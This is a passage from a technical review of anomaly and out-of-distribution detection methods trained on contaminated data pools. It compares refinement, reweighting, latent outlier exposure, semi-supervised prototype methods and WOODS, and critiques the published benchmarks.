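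The benefit grows with contamination. On CIFAR-10, the average precision of a contrastive detector without refinement already drops markedly at 2% contamination. At 10%, SRR's AUROC was 6.3 points higher than that detector's, and its average precision was higher by 12.5 points according to the abstract, or by more than 15 according to the introduction. On MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products and materials, 10% contamination lowered SRR's AUROC by less than one point, compared with more than six for the best existing detector. On Thyroid, a table of medical measurements with 2.5% contamination, SRR improved F1 by 22.9 points.

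Yoon and colleagues also found that the gains were limited when they refined the data for the final detector but not for the encoder. This is better evidence of damage to the encoder than the footnote in the CSI paper, because it comes from a detector trained on a contaminated pool.

The gains can be smaller with other detectors. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, by Patra and Ben Taieb, tests refinement with a detector that learns its own transformations of the data. At 10% contamination, repeatedly filtering out suspected outliers raised AUROC from 90.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, from 78.1% to 82.5% on MVTec and from 80.4% to 87.3% on MPDD, a set of photographs of metal parts. The filtering made no difference on images of house numbers.

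Refinement also removes many inliers. With 6% contamination on CIFAR-10, SRR could find 80% of the outliers, but only 28.2% of the inputs it flagged were outliers. In a pool of 10,000, removing the flagged inputs would delete 480 outliers and about 1,220 inliers, or 13% of all inliers. Contamination would fall from 6% to about 1.4%.

Zhang and colleagues discard far more. They split the pool into five parts and train a submodel on each, using Dinomaly, a detector that reconstructs the features of a pretrained network. All five submodels score every image, and a final detector is trained on the 40% of images with the lowest average scores. They argue that the submodels will give similar scores to a normal image but different scores to an anomaly that only one of them trained on. However, they select images by average score, not by how much the scores differ.

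On Real-IAD, a set of 150,000 images of 30 kinds of industrial object, AUROC was 93.4% with a clean pool and 91.5% at 10% contamination. Both were the best results, but the lead over SoftPatch, an earlier method for contaminated pools, narrowed from 2.0 points to 0.6. AUROC fell by 1.9 points, compared with 0.9 for PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector with no defence against contamination. Dinomaly's strength on clean data therefore probably explains much of the lead.

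### Weights instead of deletion

A method that gives suspected outliers a low weight in the training loss doesn't have to make a final decision about whether any input is an outlier. IAD, published in 2023, trains a detector in rounds. After each round, it computes a new weight for every input from its score, using a smooth curve centred on the median score. Li, Kang and Kim point out in *Beyond Clean Training Data* that centring on the median treats half the pool as suspect. In a pool of 10,000 with 100 outliers, at least 4,900 inliers would get less than the weight given at the median score.

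Their own method estimates how much of the pool is OOD and centres the weighting curve accordingly. All weights start at 1, so the first round is ordinary blind training. After each round, the method rescales the OOD scores to run from 0 to 1, updates its estimate of the OOD share and moves the weights part of the way towards their final curve. Inputs that look clearly ID keep weights close to 1, inputs near the boundary get intermediate weights, and the weights of inputs that look clearly OOD approach 0. For detectors that can learn from negative examples, the lower limit is −1, so training increases the loss on suspected outliers. Training stops when the estimated share settles.

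The slow start relies on inlier priority. Li, Kang and Kim argue that early training concentrates on the inliers anyway, so reweighting is unnecessary at first, when the scores are still unreliable.

With MNIST digits as ID data and EMNIST letters as outliers, the two weighting methods had these AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector and weights | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB, IAD | 85.6 | 82.9 | 76.5 | 65.9 |
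| DB, Li, Kang and Kim | 91.4 | 88.6 | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| VOS, IAD | 90.4 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 71.8 |
| VOS, Li, Kang and Kim | 96.0 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 79.9 |

Without weighting, DB's AUROC was 100% with a clean pool, 78.1% at 1% contamination and 52.1% at 10%. The new weights recovered 61% of the loss at 1% but only 37% at 10%. IAD did worse in every contaminated test and varied more between repetitions. With a clean pool, it lowered AUROC by up to 1.8 points, compared with at most 0.1 for the new method.

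On harder pairs of data sets, contamination lowered performance less, and the weights recovered most of the loss. With ImageNet as ID data, wildlife photographs as outliers and 1% contamination, the weights raised DB from 57.9% to 60.7%, just below its clean result of 61.0%. LRat's result on CIFAR-10 against faces does not fit this pattern. There, 1% contamination had unexpectedly raised its AUROC from 45% to 58.0%, so removing the influence of the faces should have lowered it again, but the weights raised it further, to 60.9%.

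The estimates of the OOD share look very accurate. Li, Kang and Kim report a normalised error, and their entries for IAD imply that they divide the absolute error by 0.5. If so, the estimates were within 0.1 percentage points when the true share was 1%, and within 0.8 points when it was 5%. Without the gradual transition, errors at a true share of 1% reached 0.25 points.

This accuracy is hard to reconcile with some of the detection results. For CIFAR-10 against faces, DB had an AUROC of only 62.2% after weighting, so the scores of ID images and faces overlapped heavily. Yet the estimated share was within about 0.05 percentage points of the true 1%, an error of at most about 23 images in a pool of 45,000. The scores may separate the two groups better in the pool than in the test set. Even so, no method can reliably estimate π from a contaminated pool alone when the outliers can be arbitrary,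 and these tests used outliers from an entirely different data set.

### Reconstruction early in training

If a network fits inliers first, its behaviour early in training may be more informative than its final scores. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bopeto, which trains an autoencoder on the contaminated pool for only ten iterations. After each iteration t, Bopeto measures the cosine similarity s_t between each input and its reconstruction. For each input, it then computes the standard deviation of the changes s_t − s_(t−1) across iterations. An isolation forest flags inputs whose standard deviations are easy to separate from the rest, and Bopeto deletes them.

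One input's similarity might rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while another's goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.6 and then to 0.8. Both end at 0.8, so a detector that uses only the final reconstruction can't distinguish them. The standard deviation of the changes is zero for the first input and 0.14 for the second. Masakuna and colleagues expect such irregular progress from outliers because the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly and unstably.

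Cleaning ten data sets, four of them from cybersecurity, before training eight kinds of detector improved F1 by 11.2% on average, but the gains were uneven. LOF's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.80 on one set of network attacks and from 0.16 to 0.70 on heart recordings. An ordinary autoencoder improved from 0.60 to 0.70 on the same network attacks and did not improve on five other data sets. This fits the results from the water-treatment plant, where contamination most hurt detectors that, like LOF, rely on near neighbours.

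In most comparisons, Bopeto helped autoencoders and SVDD more than IAD did, and using it before IAD worked better than IAD alone. The user doesn't have to supply π, but without it the isolation forest sets its own cut-off internally, so it flags some inputs even when the pool is clean. Above about 23% contamination, Bopeto has trouble distinguishing inliers from outliers.

### When a damaged detector chooses what to delete

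All these methods depend on scores from a model that has trained on the outliers. If contamination makes outliers look normal to the model, the methods will keep them and may delete inliers instead, so cleaning could fail when contamination has distorted the scores most.

The earlier Mahalanobis distance calculation, with 512 features and a compact group of outliers ten units from the inliers, shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose a user deletes the 10% of the pool with the highest scores. At π = 0.01, this removes almost 60% of the outliers and reduces contamination to less than 0.5%. At π = 0.05, the outliers stretch the covariance so much that the same rule removes only about 20% of them. Contamination falls to 4.4%, and the user also loses more than 9% of the inliers.

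Yoon and colleagues address this problem with an ensemble of classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the pool. They report much better results with several classifiers than with one, and attribute this to robustness against overfitting. Splitting the pool protects against a network that memorises individual outliers. But a random split leaves the contamination rate about the same in every part, so it wouldn't help in the Mahalanobis example. If the pool contains 500 similar outliers, each of five parts will have about 100, and every classifier can learn to accept that type as normal. Smaller parts also give each classifier less normal data, a trade-off that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge.

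Li, Kang and Kim address the feedback problem with gradual weights, which let them postpone decisions until the scores have improved. Masakuna and colleagues use ten iterations to take their measurements before the network has had time to memorise much. Both methods depend on inlier priority and should fail when outliers are easy to learn. Neither prevents performance from declining at high contamination, as DB's falling recovery rate and Bopeto's difficulties above 23% show. Still, these methods usually improve on blind training in the published tests, so the feedback problem limits the benefit more often than it reverses it.

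### Rare but genuine inliers

A cleaning method can remove the right number of inputs and still do harm if the inliers it removes are mostly of one kind. Masakuna and colleagues found that most of the inliers Bopeto deleted by mistake lay in sparse regions or at their edges. In an archive of healthy scans, these could be scans of people with unusual but harmless anatomy. The final detector would then learn a narrower range of healthy anatomy and raise false alarms for such patients.

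This may not show up in the usual metrics. Suppose a rare group makes up 2% of the ID data and, after cleaning, the detector gives all of it higher scores than any outlier. AUROC falls by at most two points, which a gain elsewhere could easily outweigh. FPR95 may not change at all, because its threshold allows the detector to reject 5% of ID data, which can include the whole group. To show the problem, a study would have to report false alarms for the rare group separately.

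Yoon and colleagues concede that their rule may reject many normal examples, but found in their experiments that excluding the true outliers mattered more. Masakuna and colleagues accept that rare cases can carry useful information, but they designed their method, Bopeto, on the assumption that anomalies in training data are harmful noise. They report that it keeps at least 90% of inliers. They also suggest that if cleaning a supposedly clean pool improves a detector, the deleted inliers may have been faulty, and people might need to inspect them. Average performance could improve even if the deleted inliers included valid examples from a rare group, so inspection seems the safer test.

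Zhang and colleagues criticise other filters because they may remove important normal features, but their own rule deletes 60% of a clean pool. At 10% contamination, it must delete at least 56% of the inliers. They expect this to do little harm because manufacturing keeps normal products nearly alike. That may be true of one kind of bottle cap, and the high AUROC with a clean pool supports it, but it does not hold for people or natural scenes.

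Down-weighting is gentler than removal, since an unusual inlier near the boundary keeps some influence. But an inlier that looks clearly OOD gets a weight near zero. If weights can go as low as −1, the detector learns to reject it.

### Correcting the scores with outside evidence

Information that doesn't depend on the contaminated pool could break the feedback loop. Patra and Ben Taieb's method, EPHAD, leaves the trained detector unchanged and corrects its scores when new inputs arrive. It needs neither the training data nor a value for π, so it also works with a commercial detector that the user can't retrain.

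EPHAD requires an evidence function T(x) that is higher for inputs that look normal. If the detector estimates the pool density p_pool, EPHAD replaces it with

p_new(x) = p_pool(x) · exp(T(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the result integrate to 1 and β controls the influence of the evidence. A small β gives the evidence more influence. For detectors that produce scores instead of densities, EPHAD adds T(x)/β to the inlier score, which is higher for inputs that look more ID.

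Suppose π = 0.1, β = 0.5, and perfect evidence gives every inlier a value of 1 and every outlier 0. The factor exp(T/β) is then 7.39 for inliers and 1 for outliers, and Z is 6.75. The outliers' share of the density falls from 10% to about 1.5%. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the new density is closer to p_in in Kullback–Leibler divergence than the old one exactly when the average of T(x)/β over inliers exceeds log Z. The condition holds in this example, where the average is 2 and log Z is 1.91, but checking it requires known inliers.

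For photographs, the evidence comes from CLIP. The user writes descriptions of normal and faulty objects, such as a cable with a missing wire, and T(x) measures how much better the image matches the normal descriptions. The results at 10% contamination depend heavily on how good CLIP is at the task:

| Data set and detector | Detector alone | CLIP alone | EPHAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PatchCore | 75.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
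| MVTec, PatchCore | 70.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| ViSA, CFLOW | 75.7 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| MPDD, Reverse Distillation | 75.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| Real-IAD, Reverse Distillation | 89.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

On CIFAR-10, EPHAD greatly improved all seven detectors in the study, but CLIP alone did better than any of the combinations. On Real-IAD, weak evidence lowered the score of Reverse Distillation, a good detector, by almost 20 points. The combination is most useful when the detector and the evidence correct some of each other's mistakes, as with CFLOW on ViSA, another set of industrial images. Patra and Ben Taieb state that three corrected detectors also outperformed CLIP on house numbers, but all three score below CLIP in the figures they report.

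Patra and Ben Taieb's tests on industrial images exaggerate the harm from contamination, because the outliers they added to the training pool also remained in the test set. PatchCore stores features of the training images, so it could match such an outlier to an exact copy in its memory. Its AUROC on ViSA was 27.2%, far below chance, and EPHAD raised it to 62.9%.

The best β depends on both the detector and the evidence, since the method adds two numbers that may have very different scales. One experiment on a table of letter features used LOF, which had an AUROC of 83.2%, as evidence. With β = 0.5, this evidence raised the AUROC of an isolation forest from 59.8% to 81.5%, but it raised that of COPOD, which scores how extreme an input's values are, only from 56.7% to 57.6%.

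Patra and Ben Taieb also give a formula that sets β without labels by comparing the confidence of the detector and the evidence function. It reduced some of the losses, but Reverse Distillation on Real-IAD still fell to 72.8%. As printed, the formula first converts all scores to ranks, which makes the two measured confidences nearly equal unless many scores are tied. This puts β close to 1 regardless of which source is more reliable. Patra and Ben Taieb suspect that poorly calibrated probabilities limit this version.

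Evidence that would make a poor detector by itself can still be useful. In a test with simulated thermal images of a solar power plant, 10% contamination lowered a detector's AUROC from 94.9% to 90.5%. CLIP is of no use for such images, so Patra and Ben Taieb used two rules about normal operation. Consecutive images should differ little, and an image's average temperature should be close to that day's average. The rules alone had an AUROC of only 69.5%, but adding them to the detector's scores raised the detector's AUROC to 93.5%, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

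## Training on suspected outliers as negative examples

Deleting a suspected outlier protects the detector but discards an example of what it has to find. Qiu and colleagues instead keep suspected outliers in training and reverse their loss, so that the network learns to give them high OOD scores. Their method, latent outlier exposure (LOE), works like outlier exposure, except that the outlier labels are latent and the method has to infer them. Mistakes can do more harm than in refinement, because reversing the loss on an inlier trains the detector to reject similar inliers.

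### Two losses and a hidden label

LOE needs a detector with a loss L_n that is low for normal data, and an opposite loss L_a that is low for outliers. Both use the same network. Each of the N inputs in the pool has a hidden label y_i, which is 0 for normal and 1 for outlier, and training minimises

L(θ, y) = Σ [(1 − y_i) L_n(x_i) + y_i L_a(x_i)]

over both the network's parameters θ and the labels y. Exactly αN labels must equal 1, where α is the contamination rate that the user assumes. The method alternates between two updates:

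1. With the network fixed, compute S_i = L_n(x_i) − L_a(x_i) for every input. Label the share α with the highest values as outliers and the rest as normal.
2. With the labels fixed, adjust the network by one gradient step.

Changing a label from 0 to 1 lowers the total loss by S_i, so the ranking rule gives the best labels for the current network. If both losses are bounded below, the procedure converges to a local optimum, though its labels may be wrong. In practice, Qiu and colleagues rank the inputs within each training batch. They start with one or two passes of blind training, so LOE also relies on inlier priority.

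The OOD score for new inputs is L_n alone. Qiu and colleagues leave out L_a because later outliers may differ from those in the pool.

The simplest pair of losses builds on Deep SVDD, which places normal data near a fixed centre. If d is an input's distance from the centre, the loss is L_n = d² for normal data and L_a = 1/d² for outliers. The inverse loss comes from Deep SAD, which *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* introduced for labelled outliers. The paper also reports that training diverged with −d² because that loss has no lower limit.

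Most of the LOE experiments use neural transformation learning (NTL), which learns several ways of transforming an input. For normal data, each transformed view should resemble the original and differ from the other views. A number p_k between 0 and 1 measures how well view k meets this condition. The losses are L_n = −Σ log p_k and L_a = −Σ log(1 − p_k). Both are contrastive, but they compare views of one input, so they do not push different inputs apart as SimCLR's loss does.

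### One update on ten points

Suppose a user applies Deep SVDD to a pool of ten points and correctly assumes that 20% are outliers. The true outliers are the points with squared distances of 1.5 and 4.0.

| L_n = d² | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_a = 1/d² | 5.00 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
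| S = L_n − L_a | −4.80 | −3.03 | −2.10 | −1.50 | −1.07 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| True origin | ID | ID | ID | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD |
| Label y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method labels the points at 2.0 and 4.0 as outliers, so it finds one outlier, misses the other and mislabels an unusual inlier. The total loss is 6.05, with 5.30 from the eight points labelled normal and 0.75 from the other two. The true labels would give a higher loss of 6.72, so minimising the loss leads to the wrong labels. Without the fixed share, the method would label all three points beyond d² = 1 as outliers, and the number of points labelled as outliers would depend on the scale of the network's output.

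The gradient step then pulls the eight points towards the centre and pushes the other two away. Because all the points share one network, a change that pulls in the other seven inliers will often pull in the unusual one too, so a later ranking may correct its label. If every point moved independently, the missed outlier would move closer to the centre and the unusual inlier would move further away, making the mistake permanent.

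This is the "hard" version of LOE. The "soft" version chooses the same two points but sets their labels to 0.5, so each gets the average of the two losses, (d² + 1/d²)/2. That average is smallest at d² = 1, so training pulls suspected outliers towards that distance and the other points towards the centre. The unusual inlier at 2.0 still moves inward, but with a little over a third of the normal pull. With NTL, the soft loss is smallest when every p_k is 0.5.

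### Results on images and video

Qiu and colleagues compared LOE with blind training and with a simple form of refinement that drops the highest-scoring share α of each batch. The comparison with refinement helps show what using suspected outliers as negative examples adds to removing them. It does not test LOE against the full refinement algorithm of Yoon and colleagues, which uses an ensemble. The results below are AUROC in percent, with α set to the true contamination rate.

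| Data and detector | π | Clean pool | Blind | Refinement | Hard LOE | Soft LOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NTL | 10% | 95.7 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MHRot | 10% | 88.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, NTL | 10% | 94.7 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| MVTec, NTL | 10% | 97.4 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| MVTec, NTL | 20% | 97.4 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
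| Video, NTL | 10% | – | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| Video, NTL | 20% | – | 76.0 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| Video, NTL | 30% | – | 66.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 71.5 |

LOE came within 0.8 points of clean training on CIFAR-10 with NTL, recovering 82% of the performance lost to contamination. With MHRot, a network that predicts how an image has been rotated and shifted, it recovered only 57%. Batch size may explain part of the difference. The MHRot runs used batches of ten, so at α = 10% the method labels exactly one image per batch as an outlier. About 35% of these batches contain no outliers, so the method must mislabel an inlier in each of them, however good its ranking. Random variation in the number of outliers matters much less with NTL's batches of 500.

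The image tests with NTL used a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so the hidden outliers could affect only the small networks on top of it. In the video test, the researchers trained the encoder too. The videos show a pedestrian walkway, and the outliers are frames with unusual objects or events. The hard version did worse than blind training at every contamination rate in this test, and it fell from 82.3% to 59.6% when π rose from 10% to 20%. Training the encoder may make it easier for the network to fit its own wrong labels, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

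Refinement also did worse than blind training on the video at 10% and 20%, so the ranking itself was probably poor. The soft version did best of the four at all three rates, which fits its purpose of limiting the damage from overconfident labels.

### Better than clean training?

On 30 tabular data sets with 10% contamination, LOE sometimes did better than the same detector trained on a clean pool. With NTL, the soft version had a higher F1 than clean training on about half of the data sets, though by less than half a point on several. On Thyroid, F1 was 77.8% with a clean pool, 43.4% with blind training on the contaminated pool and 82.4% with LOE. On a set of speech features, F1 was 9.5% with a clean pool and 50.8% with LOE. Qiu and colleagues conclude that hidden outliers can provide a useful training signal, much as labelled ones do in outlier exposure.

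The way they made the outliers weakens this conclusion. For the tabular sets and MVTec, they took anomalies from the test set, added random noise and put the copies in the training pool. They gave the noise the same variance as the anomalies to limit the leak of test information, but each feature of a copy still has a correlation of about 0.71 with the same feature of its original. A method that trains on these copies as negative examples is therefore learning from noisy versions of the outliers it will be tested on. The noise also spreads the copies out, which may make them easier to find in the pool.

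This design could explain much of the gain on the speech data, where the detector trained on a clean pool had an AUROC of only 62.5%. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a safer protocol. It adds 193 anomalous images to 3,629 clean MVTec images and removes the same 193 from the test set, which leaves 1,065 anomalous images for evaluation. No image is in both sets, though the test images may still show the same types of defect as the added ones.

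LOE's tabular results were also uneven. On a set of letter features, the hard version with NTL had an F1 of 25.4%, compared with 36.4% for blind training. With another detector, internal contrastive learning, neither version of LOE recovered more than a few points of a 62-point loss on a set of handwritten digits. The paper's summary that LOE does better "consistently" holds on average, but not for every data set or version.

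### When the assumed share is wrong

Qiu and colleagues tested wrong values of α on CIFAR-10 with NTL by varying the assumed and true shares of outliers separately. When α was wrong by five percentage points, the hard version lost at most 1.4 points of AUROC, and it always did better than blind training. When α was too low, the hard version also did better than refinement with the same wrong value.

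The soft version also always did better than blind training, and it did better than refinement when α was off by up to 15 percentage points. It tolerated overestimates especially well. If α is 15% and the true rate is 10%, a pool of 10,000 has 1,000 outliers but gets 1,500 outlier labels, so at least 500 of those labels go to inliers. The hard version trains the network to reject these inliers, while the soft version treats them as a compromise between inlier and outlier.

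LOE tolerated a wrong α on CIFAR-10, where it worked best. The hard version failed in the video test even with the correct α, so this tolerance may not extend to data where the ranking is poor. A clean pool is also difficult, because any positive α makes LOE label inliers as outliers.

### Marked outliers in a contaminated pool

Labelling a few examples by hand removes some of the guesswork. Deep SAD gives unlabelled data and labelled inliers the loss d², as in Deep SVDD, and labelled outliers the loss 1/d², where d is the distance from a fixed centre in the network's output space. It does not try to find the outliers that remain unlabelled, and *RoSAS* (2023) criticises it for pulling every unlabelled input, including hidden outliers, towards the same centre. Ruff and colleagues, who developed Deep SAD, expected the labelled outliers to help the network recognise similar ones in the pool,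 and Deep SAD was the most robust method in their comparison.

Elsa, the method that Han and colleagues developed, uses a contrastive encoder and several centres, called prototypes, in place of Deep SAD's single one. It works in three steps:

1. Train an encoder f with a contrastive loss on the unlabelled data and the labelled inliers.
2. Group the features into clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. For dogs, one prototype might represent bulldogs and another huskies.
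3. Train the encoder further so that labelled outliers move away from the prototypes and all other images move towards them.

The last step uses the normality score S(x) = log Σ exp(sim(f(x), p)/τ), summed over the prototypes p. Images that look more ID score higher. The loss is 1/(C − S) for a labelled outlier and 1/S for any other image, where C is the highest possible score. The method recomputes the prototypes every few passes because the features keep changing.

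Elsa determines when to stop training by measuring how well the network separates ordinary images from heavily distorted copies, which serve as artificial outliers. This measure correlated at 0.91 with detection performance on the test set, so it may be a useful substitute when no clean test data exist. An extended version, Elsa+, adds CSI's rotated images and averages the scores of several altered copies.

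Elsa was designed for contaminated training data, but it treats every unlabelled image as normal, a weakness that *RoSAS* also describes in Deep SAD. The gradient of 1/S is larger when S is low, so training pulls a suspicious image at least as strongly as a typical one. Any protection has to come from the labelled outliers, the prototypes and early stopping.

### HSCL's three losses

Wang and colleagues address this weakness with sample weights. Their method, hierarchical semi-supervised contrastive learning (HSCL), trains the encoder and the prototypes together by adding three losses:

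- The sample-to-sample loss is the usual contrastive loss, with rotated images as extra negatives.
- The sample-to-prototype loss pulls labelled inliers and unlabelled images towards their nearest prototype. It pushes labelled outliers away until their cosine similarity to every prototype is zero or less.
- The normal-to-abnormal loss pulls probable inliers together and pushes them away from the labelled outliers.

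HSCL gives a labelled inlier a weight of 1 and an unlabelled image a weight of w = (c + 1)/2, where c is the image's cosine similarity to the nearest prototype. The weight determines how much an image influences the prototypes and how likely it is to be selected as a probable inlier. To be selected, an image must also have w above a threshold, and 0.4 worked best in a test with aeroplanes as the ID class. The weighting is mild, since an image at right angles to its nearest prototype still has a weight of 0.5 and passes that threshold. Unlike LOE, HSCL uses only labelled outliers as negatives and reduces the influence of suspected ones.

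The OOD score is the negated similarity to the nearest prototype. HSCL worked best with a single prototype, and Wang and colleagues suggest that extra prototypes may move towards hidden outliers. But Elsa+ failed to converge with one prototype and needed many.

To find out which parts matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The figures are AUROC in percent:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
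|---|---|---|---|
| Full HSCL | 97.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Without sample-to-sample loss | 89.8 | 72.9 | 67.0 |
| Without sample-to-prototype loss | 82.9 | 85.5 | 70.3 |
| Without normal-to-abnormal loss | 94.1 | 85.3 | 87.1 |

All three losses contribute, but the large drop without prototypes has several possible causes. Removing the prototypes also removes the sample weights and forces the method to use nearest neighbours for its score, which makes it vulnerable to stored outliers. The ablation does not include a version that keeps the prototypes but weights every unlabelled image equally, so it cannot show how much the weights help.

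In the main CIFAR-10 test, the methods that use labels for 5% of the data compare as follows:

| Method | Clean pool | 5% contamination | 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 77.9 | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| Elsa | 85.7 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Elsa+ | 95.2 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| HSCL | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.3 |

HSCL loses only 0.6 points at 10% contamination, while CSI loses almost ten under blind training, but the comparison is unequal because CSI has no labels. HSCL's 5% share of labels corresponds to roughly 250 labelled inliers and 250 labelled outliers, compared with about 560 hidden outliers at 10% contamination. The labelled inliers give HSCL a small sample known to be clean. Elsa+ is a fairer comparison because it has the same share of labels, and it loses 4.1 points. HSCL's design therefore seems to explain some of its robustness, but the results do not show how it would perform without labels.

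### Combining several signals

*Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, by Das and Bhuyan, needs far fewer labels, only ten marked anomalies per type of product. It builds on adaptive deviation learning (ADL), which both researchers helped develop. Their detector also trains on artificial defects, made by pasting irregular patches of texture onto training images. It gives less weight to unlabelled images with a high loss, since many may be hidden anomalies. With the paper's settings, an image with a loss of 1.0 gets about a sixth of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1.

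The detector computes three signals for a new image. The deviation score measures how far the image's most suspicious patches depart from a reference distribution. The segmentation score comes from a predicted map of defective pixels. The uncertainty score is highest when the network gives the image a 50% chance of being anomalous. A weighted geometric mean combines the three scores, with weights of 0.55 for deviation, 0.35 for segmentation and 0.10 for uncertainty. A low score lowers this mean more than it would lower an arithmetic mean with the same weights. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, in that order, give 0.39 instead of 0.58.

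At 10% contamination, the combined score had an AUROC of 95.5% on MVTec, compared with 94.1% for deviation alone, 93.9% for segmentation and 62.2% for uncertainty. On VisA, it was one point better than deviation alone. Combining signals therefore adds little to the best single signal. The uncertainty score's weakness is unsurprising, because it gives an image with a 99% chance of being anomalous the same low value as one with a 1% chance.

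The full method's lead over LOE is harder to judge. In their main comparison on MVTec, Das and Bhuyan report 95.7% for their method and 83.8% for soft LOE at 10% contamination, but Qiu and colleagues reported 95.4% for soft LOE on the same data at the same rate. Das and Bhuyan ran LOE with a different pretrained network from the one Qiu and colleagues used for MVTec, which could explain their lower LOE result. The comparison with ADL is more informative because the new method builds on ADL. Its lead over ADL on MVTec grew from 3.3 points at 10% contamination to 5.6 at 20%. The labelled anomalies and the combined score could both contribute to this lead. However, the hidden outliers were noisy copies of test anomalies, as in the LOE tests on MVTec.

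### Familiar and unfamiliar outliers

Most of these experiments cannot show whether learning from hidden outliers helps detect new kinds of outlier, because the pool and the test set contained the same kinds. Scoring with L_n alone is a sensible precaution, but the network that computes L_n has still learned from the particular outliers in the pool.

Experiments with labelled outliers provide better evidence. Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SAD on a clean pool plus labelled outliers from one foreign CIFAR-10 class, then tested it on all nine foreign classes. Without labels, Deep SAD is identical to Deep SVDD, which had an AUROC of 60.9%. With 5% labelled data, AUROC rose to 77.9%. Each foreign class has the same number of test images, so the overall AUROC is the average across the nine classes. Even perfect detection of the labelled class would add only 39.1/9, or 4.3 points, so the other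 eight classes must have gained an average of at least 14 points. Labelled outliers from more classes improved detection further.

The training loss affects how well a detector generalises from labelled outliers to new kinds. Ruff and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier, trained to separate normal data from labelled outliers, detected new kinds of outlier poorly when it had few labels. Deep SAD also trains the network to map normal data close to a central point, so it can detect an outlier by its distance from that point even if the outlier resembles none of the labelled ones.

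The choice of outliers also matters, and a poor choice may do harm. Han and colleagues list Elsa+'s results for each pair of normal and anomaly classes. Judging by the experiment's design, the anomaly class probably supplied the labelled outliers, while the test covered all nine foreign classes. If so, with cats as the ID class and 10% contamination, AUROC was 60.9% when the labelled outliers were dogs, compared with 69.7 to 86.8% when they came from other classes. Pushing dogs away from the prototypes may also push away cats that look like them. LOE could cause the same problem when it reverses the loss for outliers that closely resemble inliers.

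Results with separate data sets point to similar limits. Wang and colleagues trained HSCL with all of CIFAR-10 as ID data and small ImageNet pictures as labelled outliers:

| Test outliers | CSI, no labelled outliers | Elsa+ | HSCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.3 | 96.4 | 99.8 |
| LSUN | 90.3 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| SVHN | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 88.4 |

The two methods with labelled outliers did better than CSI on ImageNet, which supplied those outliers, and on the scenes in LSUN. Despite their large and varied set of negative examples, they did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the ID data most closely. The methods also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain every difference.

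Hidden outliers could therefore help a detector recognise new kinds of outlier as well as familiar ones, provided that the method labels them correctly and that they differ from ID data in ways the new kinds share. LOE has the harder task because it must infer its labels, and its failures on video show that this inference can go badly wrong. A pool contaminated by one recurring fault also has much less variety than nine classes of photographs, so better detection of that fault is weak evidence that the detector will recognise others.

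## Adding a clean labelled set to the contaminated pool

A method that also has a clean labelled set can compare the pool with data known to be ID, which LOE cannot do. In the standard experiment, a method has 25,000 labelled images and a pool that mixes more images of the same classes with outliers. The best methods have an FPR95 below 2% in this setting. These scores depend heavily on the test outliers coming from the same data set as the pool's outliers.

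### WOODS: reject as much of the pool as possible

If a detector's false-alarm rate is fixed, the only way to reject more of the pool is to reject more outliers. This is the idea behind WOODS, the algorithm of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, which trains a classifier and a detector together. The goal is to

minimise the share of pool inputs accepted as ID

subject to two limits:

- the detector rejects at most a share α of the clean inputs
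- the classification loss on the clean inputs is at most τ.

The detector uses the classifier's own outputs. If f_j(x) is the output for class j, before conversion to a probability, the OOD score is the energy

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_j(x))

A large output for any class gives a low energy. WOODS accepts an input if its energy is below zero. A count of accepted inputs has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with the smooth function 1/(1 + exp(wE)), which is close to 1 when the energy is very low and close to 0 when it is very high. The network learns the slope w. Katz-Samuels and colleagues print the opposite sign, which amounts to a negative w. They set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the loss of the classifier before this training.

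Gradient descent does not by itself respect limits, so WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns each limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. Let u be the amount by which the network exceeds a limit, so u is negative when there is room to spare. The penalty is

λu + βu²/2 if βu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

The second expression does not depend on u, so a limit that the network meets comfortably has no influence on the gradient. Each limit has its own λ and β. Training works as follows:

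1. Start from a classifier trained on the clean labelled set.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images and 128 pool images. Add the two penalties to the smoothed share of pool images accepted, and adjust the network by one gradient step. Repeat for a full pass.
3. After the pass, raise λ in proportion to u for a limit that the network exceeds, and lower it for one with room to spare.
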